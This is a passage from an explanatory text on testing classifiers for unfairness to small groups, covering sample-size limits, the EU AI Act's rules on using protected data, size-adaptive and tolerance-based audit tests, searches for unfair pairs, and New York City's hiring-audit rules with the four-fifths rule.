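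Someone can also deliberately choose a metric that permits discrimination. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that with the wrong metric, every classifier can count as individually fair. This happens, for example, when the recorded features distinguish every person from every other, as fingerprints or DNA would, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1.

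Few regulators would accept such a metric for everyone. A metric that puts only one small group at distance 1 from everybody else is harder to notice, because it looks reasonable for every pair in a sample without the group. FACE can produce this kind of metric even if nobody intends to discriminate. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* makes the underlying point that we cannot use individual fairness to judge how two people are treated if their similarity is low.

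Collecting more attributes makes small groups easier to find, but it also gives more grounds for calling two people different. The bank can record an attribute to check its data without giving that attribute any weight in the metric.

Räz shows that scores can be manipulated even when the metric is sound. Suppose a group is over-represented among people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. An employer can lower all scores in that range to 0.4 and subtract 0.1 from every higher score. No two scores move further apart, so a metric-fair scoring rule stays metric-fair. If 60% of the group and 20% of other people are spread evenly over that range, and another 20% of each have higher scores, the group's average falls by 0.05 and everyone else's by 0.03. A check on group averages could detect this if the group is large enough to measure.

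### People whom data collection cannot reach

Stratified sampling cannot target a group that nobody has named, and a coverage search can find gaps only in recorded attributes. Some named groups also have too few members to provide a larger sample. If only 20 people with a certain kind of history have ever applied for a loan and 70% of them repaid, the margin of error for future applicants of that kind is about 20 percentage points, and the bank has no other past applicants like them to add to its data.

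Other people avoid being recorded, perhaps because they distrust the bank or fear what the authorities might do with the data. Those who agree to take part may differ from those who do not. Suppose 30% of a group take part and 90% of them repay. Without further assumptions, the repayment rate for the whole group could be anywhere between 27% and 97%. More volunteers of the same kind would make the 90% figure more precise but would not show how many of the others repay.

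### What European law requires and allows

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training data for high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to be relevant and sufficiently representative. This does not ensure that the data include enough members of a small group, since a sample of 1,000 that matches the population exactly contains only one foreign-history applicant.

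Article 10 also requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to look for harmful biases and correct them. This can require data on race, health, religion and other characteristics that EU law specially protects. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

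The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The permission applies earlier so that providers can lawfully look for bias before they are required to.

Under the new rules in *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, an organisation may use specially protected data only where strictly necessary. The EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers in January to keep this limit, the National Law Review reported. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. For a group missing from its data, a bank could argue that synthetic people only repeat the bank's own assumptions. The extension of the rules to other systems permits bias checks but does not require them.

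A foreign credit history is not in itself a specially protected characteristic, so a bank could record the flag under ordinary data protection rules. The bank would need the special permission to check an intersection such as foreign-history applicants of one ethnic origin. Two of the conditions make small groups harder to protect. The bank must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends, so it may have to collect the data again after retraining the model. It also must not give other parties access to the data, so ten banks that each have ten members of a group cannot use this permission to pool their records into a sample of 100.

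## Testing a finished classifier for unfairness to small groups

A bank usually tests a finished classifier on a held-out test set, which consists of records it kept out of training. This shows whether the classifier merely fits its training data, but it tends to miss unfairness to a group absent from the bank's records. If the bank's 1,000 records include nobody with a foreign credit history, no test set taken from them will include such applicants. A fresh random sample may include some, unless it comes from a source that excludes the group.

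### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the bank divides a fresh sample of 1,000 applicants into 500 separate pairs and finds no unfair pair. If a share q of all pairs in the population were unfair, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^500, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.6%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% of pairs are unfair. If n independent pairs include no unfair pair, the upper limit is about 3/n, because (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−qn) and e^(−3) is about 5%.

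All the unfair pairs that limit allows could involve a single small group. If a group is 0.3% of the population, about 0.6% of all pairs contain one member and one outsider, and every one of those pairs could be unfair. For the foreign-history applicants, who are 0.1% of the population, the loan formula with v = −0.4 makes about 0.14% of all pairs unfair, so a sample of 500 pairs has a 49% chance of containing no unfair pair. Lowering the limit to 0.14% takes about 2,100 pairs (4,200 people) with no unfair pair among them. The 3/n limit does not apply when all possible pairs are compared, because those pairs are not independent.

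One unfair pair proves that a classifier violates perfect metric fairness. A test of group fairness needs many more people because it has to estimate an average. Suppose the bank approves 50% of domestic applicants, a rate it knows accurately, but only 40% of foreign-history applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, the bank needs

n = [1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 194

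members of the group. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

| Group's true approval rate (others: 50%) | Group members needed | Random applicants needed for a group of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 783 | 783,000 |
| 40% | 194 | 194,000 |
| 30% | 47 | 47,000 |
| 20% | 20 | 20,000 |

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives formulas of this kind for approval rates and for error rates. Comparing error rates requires more people. For example, the rate at which the bank refuses creditworthy applicants is calculated only from applicants who would repay, so if half of all applicants would repay, the figures in the table double.

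Audits often test small groups on little data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares approval rates for any group with at least 100 test records, and error rates if the group also has at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. One of its comparisons, of how well a model predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital, uses 43 readmissions in one racial group and 31 in another. With rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 23 percentage points. Changing how the computer carries out a model's arithmetic can also flip borderline verdicts. When the study did this to its tests of whether gaps exceeded five percentage points, one set of changes flipped 6 of the 17 verdicts that sampling error had left unsettled and none of the 43 settled ones.

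### Tests that adapt to group size

A common audit compares the measured gap with a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points, regardless of the group's size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement called SAFT in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. SAFT counts approvals and refusals inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error and relies on a bell-curve approximation.

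Otherwise, SAFT uses a Bayesian test that starts by treating every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then updates on the counts and draws many plausible values for the gap. If the middle 95% of these values excludes zero, SAFT reports a violation.

Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 different ways. For one small group, the ten-point threshold signalled unfairness in about half the splits, while SAFT never did. On Adult, SAFT detected a gap in a large group that the threshold missed. SAFT's consistent results on small groups are not by themselves evidence that it is right about them, because a test that can hardly ever detect anything would also give consistent results.

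The smallest disadvantage SAFT can detect depends on what share of people the classifier refuses overall. If it refuses half of everyone, SAFT reports that a group of ten is at a disadvantage only when at least nine members are refused. If the classifier's true refusal rate for such a group is 80%, the chance of nine or ten refusals is 38%, so the test would usually miss the unfairness. If the classifier refuses 90% of everyone, SAFT cannot report a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even when all of them are refused.

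Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), defines the "resolution limit" as the smallest gap that a test can detect in a group of a given size. Groups below a certain size fall in a "no-power zone", where the test can't detect a gap of any size. Under SAFT's starting assumptions, groups of four or fewer are in this zone when the classifier refuses half of all people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses "resolution limit" slightly differently, for the point at which the uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. With an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points for a group of ten, 10 for a group of 100 and 3 for a group of 1,000.

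Shrinkage steadies the estimates for small groups by pulling them towards the overall average. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use it to measure whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different groups. They give a group's own average the weight n/(n + λ), where n is the group's size and λ is a number the auditor chooses, and give the overall average the remaining weight. If we apply this formula to approval rates with λ = 20 and the overall rate is 50%, a group of ten with an approval rate of 20% gets an estimate of 40%.

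Pulling a small group's estimate toward the overall average makes sense if small groups usually resemble everyone else, but it hides any group that differs. A group with no members in the data gets a weight of zero, so its estimate equals the overall average and its gap appears to be exactly zero. SAFT's Bayesian interval for the same group's approval rate would run from 2.5% to 97.5%, which at least shows that the rate is unknown.

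Testing many groups makes detection harder still. If a bank tests 100 separate groups at the 5% level and treats all of them fairly, it should expect about five false alarms. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05%. Detecting an approval rate of 40% instead of 50% then requires about 463 group members rather than 194. At that level, an exact test against a rate of 50% could not find a significant gap for a group of ten, even if the bank refused all ten. SAFT applies corrections for multiple tests. Cherian and Candès's *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead resamples the test data to obtain bounds for many groups at once, and flags those whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.

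### Who has to prove what

Auditors disagree about what to conclude when a test finds no significant gap in a tiny group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its gaps contain zero. Having less data therefore makes certification easier, because the interval for a tiny group is so wide that it nearly always contains zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. This avoids failing a model for a trivial gap in a huge group, but flagging a gap in a small group still requires strong evidence.

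*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) concerns software that helps decide whether health insurance will cover a treatment. It rejects the inference that groups are similar because a test finds no significant difference between them. It uses significance tests only for screening and bases its main assessment on confidence intervals and a tolerance band.

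Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, put the burden of proof on the firm. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. This standard is hard to meet for small groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points and an approval rate known to be 50% for everyone else, a perfectly fair classifier needs about 860 group members for an 80% chance of passing. If the group makes up 0.1% of applicants, a random sample would need about 860,000 applicants to include that many.

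*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimist's and a pessimist's way of testing whether a model performs well enough for every group. The optimist presumes that it does and uses the top of each group's confidence interval, while the pessimist presumes that it does not and uses the bottom. If a model is right about five of a group's ten members, the optimist calls it fair as long as the required accuracy is no higher than 76%, and the pessimist only if it is no higher than 24%. If the model is right about 500 of 1,000 members, those limits are 53% and 47%.

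Himmelreich and colleagues warn that the optimist's rule can reward a developer for not collecting data. They tested this on benchmark datasets by training models on increasing numbers of members of the worst-served group. Both figures tended to rise, so the incentive did not appear. But the models' accuracy for that group also tended to rise as the training data grew. A bank that only adds test data to a finished model gets no such improvement, so it still has an incentive not to collect data.

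The pessimist's rule is flawed for tiny groups because its standard error, like the Wald test's, is zero when the model classifies every member correctly. A group of one correctly classified person therefore gets a guaranteed accuracy of 100%. A Bayesian interval would fix this, but a strict pessimist would then reject nearly every classifier, since almost every population contains groups of a few people. Huang and Hooker's third verdict describes the data most accurately. They recommend responding to it by collecting more data or following a procedure agreed in advance. If the group has no more members to sample, that procedure needs another kind of evidence.

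### Testing with invented applicants

Metric fairness has an advantage here because it applies to pairs of possible people, so an auditor who knows the similarity metric and can query the classifier can invent both members of a pair. In the loan example, the auditor submits two files with a repayment score of 0.6 that differ only in the foreign-history flag. With v = −0.4, the classifier returns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which proves the violation even if nobody with a foreign history has ever applied. If the bank reveals only its randomly drawn offers and refusals, submitting each file about 24 times gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

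Huang and Hooker's analysis of car insurance quotes is an example. The news organisation ProPublica published quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for one standard driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, in 923 zip codes. The analysis therefore did not need real customers like her in each place. After adjusting for average claims costs and for location in Chicago, they found that all 34 insurers charged more in mostly non-white zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year.

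The insurance industry had objected that ProPublica's original analysis used average claims costs, which are an imperfect stand-in for each insurer's own estimate of risk. Inventing the driver did not settle this dispute, which is about the metric because it concerns which zip codes count as alike.

### Searching for unfair pairs

A single pair of profiles is enough to test a simple loan formula, but a flexible classifier may treat the group unfairly only for certain combinations of features. If profiles have 50 yes-or-no features, including the foreign-history flag, an auditor who changes the flag in every possible profile has about 563 trillion pairs to check, which would take almost 18 years at a million pairs a second.

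Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, replace this with a guided search followed by a statistical test:

1. The auditor takes a set of real people with known outcomes. For each person x₀ with outcome y₀, the search changes the features in small steps, each in the direction that most increases loss(h(x), y₀) − λ·d(x, x₀)². The first term rewards bad predictions, and the second keeps the invented person similar to the real one.
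2. The auditor divides the loss for the invented person by the loss for the real one. A ratio near 1 means that the search found no serious difference in treatment.
3. The auditor averages the ratios and subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which gives a lower confidence bound. If the bound exceeds 1.25, the test rejects the claim that the classifier is fair.

In the loan example, the ratio is 3.4 when the search starts from a domestic applicant who repaid and has a score of 0.6 and reaches the applicant's foreign-history twin. As Maity and colleagues point out, the search can therefore expose unfairness to a group missing from the audit data.

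They tested four classifiers on Adult, repeating the experiment ten times. Their metric ignores differences along the combinations of features that best predict gender and race. "Project" removes these combinations before training, "Reductions" enforces group fairness, and SenSR is the training method with imaginary neighbours described earlier. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners.

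| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Gap in error rates by gender (points) | Average lower bound on the loss ratio | Runs in which the test found unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 15.1 | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Project | 82.5% | 14.7 | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 0.1 | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 7.4 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

Reductions almost eliminated the gap between men and women but scored worse than the ordinary network on the individual test. An auditor who looked only at group averages would have preferred it. SenSR's good result is less surprising, because its developers designed it to resist this kind of search and it was trained with a metric built in the same way.

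The test can still clear a classifier that is unfair to a small number of people. If the search finds a ratio of 3.4 for 5% of the audit set and 1 for everyone else, the average is 1.12, below the limit of 1.25. Maity and colleagues can control the rate of false alarms however long the search runs, but they cannot guarantee that it finds unfairness where it exists. They recommend running it for as long as the budget allows. Only a formal certificate can show that no unfair pair exists. The method also suits a bank's own staff better than an outside auditor, because the search needs the model's gradients to choose the direction of each step.

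Some of the applicants the search invents could not exist. The search treats the foreign-history flag as a continuous number, so it may settle on 0.4 or a negative value unless the auditor restricts the flag to 0 or 1. Even a valid flag can contradict the rest of the file, for instance if the applicant also has 20 years of domestic repayments. An auditor can learn little about how a classifier treats real applicants from its output for such a profile.

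An auditor can also change too little in a file. A bank's model might ignore the flag but penalise a short domestic record, which most foreign-history applicants have. Changing only the flag would not reveal that penalty. The auditor has to know what a typical file from the group looks like, which is hard to learn when the data contain no files from that group.

An auditor who uses a wrong metric makes the wrong comparison. In the earlier example of foreign records that leave out some repayments, v = 0 is unfair, but an auditor who compares applicants with equal scores finds no difference. Errors in the metric can also cause false alarms. In a simulation, Maity and colleagues rotated the direction that the metric ignores by five and ten degrees, and the test began to reject some fair classifiers.

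### New York City's hiring audits and the four-fifths rule

Regulators have mostly asked for group averages. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate.

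DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows an auditor to leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP added this exception in the final version, after public comments on two drafts. The auditor must justify the omission, and the published summary must still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. Readers can therefore work out the missing ratio unless the category has no applicants.

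In DCWP's example, with 2,571 applicants, 3 of the 14 combined categories fall below 2%, and together they contain 73 people. Every calculation also leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The summary is only required to report how many of them there are.

The 2% threshold is a poor guide to whether there is enough evidence, because it depends on a category's share of applicants rather than the number of people in it. Among a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000, about a hundred times as many as it takes to detect a ten-point gap. Another of DCWP's examples has only 168 applicants, so the auditor must include a category of four people, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, and their rate of 75% ties for the highest, so the other categories' rates are compared with it.

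The city's rules set no minimum impact ratio, but auditors often compare ratios with the four-fifths rule from US federal guidelines on hiring. The rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. In the larger DCWP example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90.

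Chance can easily produce either result. If the tool selected these women at the same underlying rate as white men, the most selected category, a group of 17 would still fall below four-fifths about 25% of the time. If their true impact ratio were only 0.7, the group would pass about 25% of the time. With large groups, a tool can pass the rule despite a gap too large to be due to chance. For example, with 10,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 41% give a ratio of 0.82, which passes.

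DCWP lets an employer base one of these audits on test data, meaning data that do not come from the tool's actual use, such as invented candidates, only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The employer must explain how the test data were produced. An employer with enough records overall cannot use test data for the audit, even if those records contain nobody from a particular category. It could still test the tool on invented members of that category, but only in addition to the required audit.
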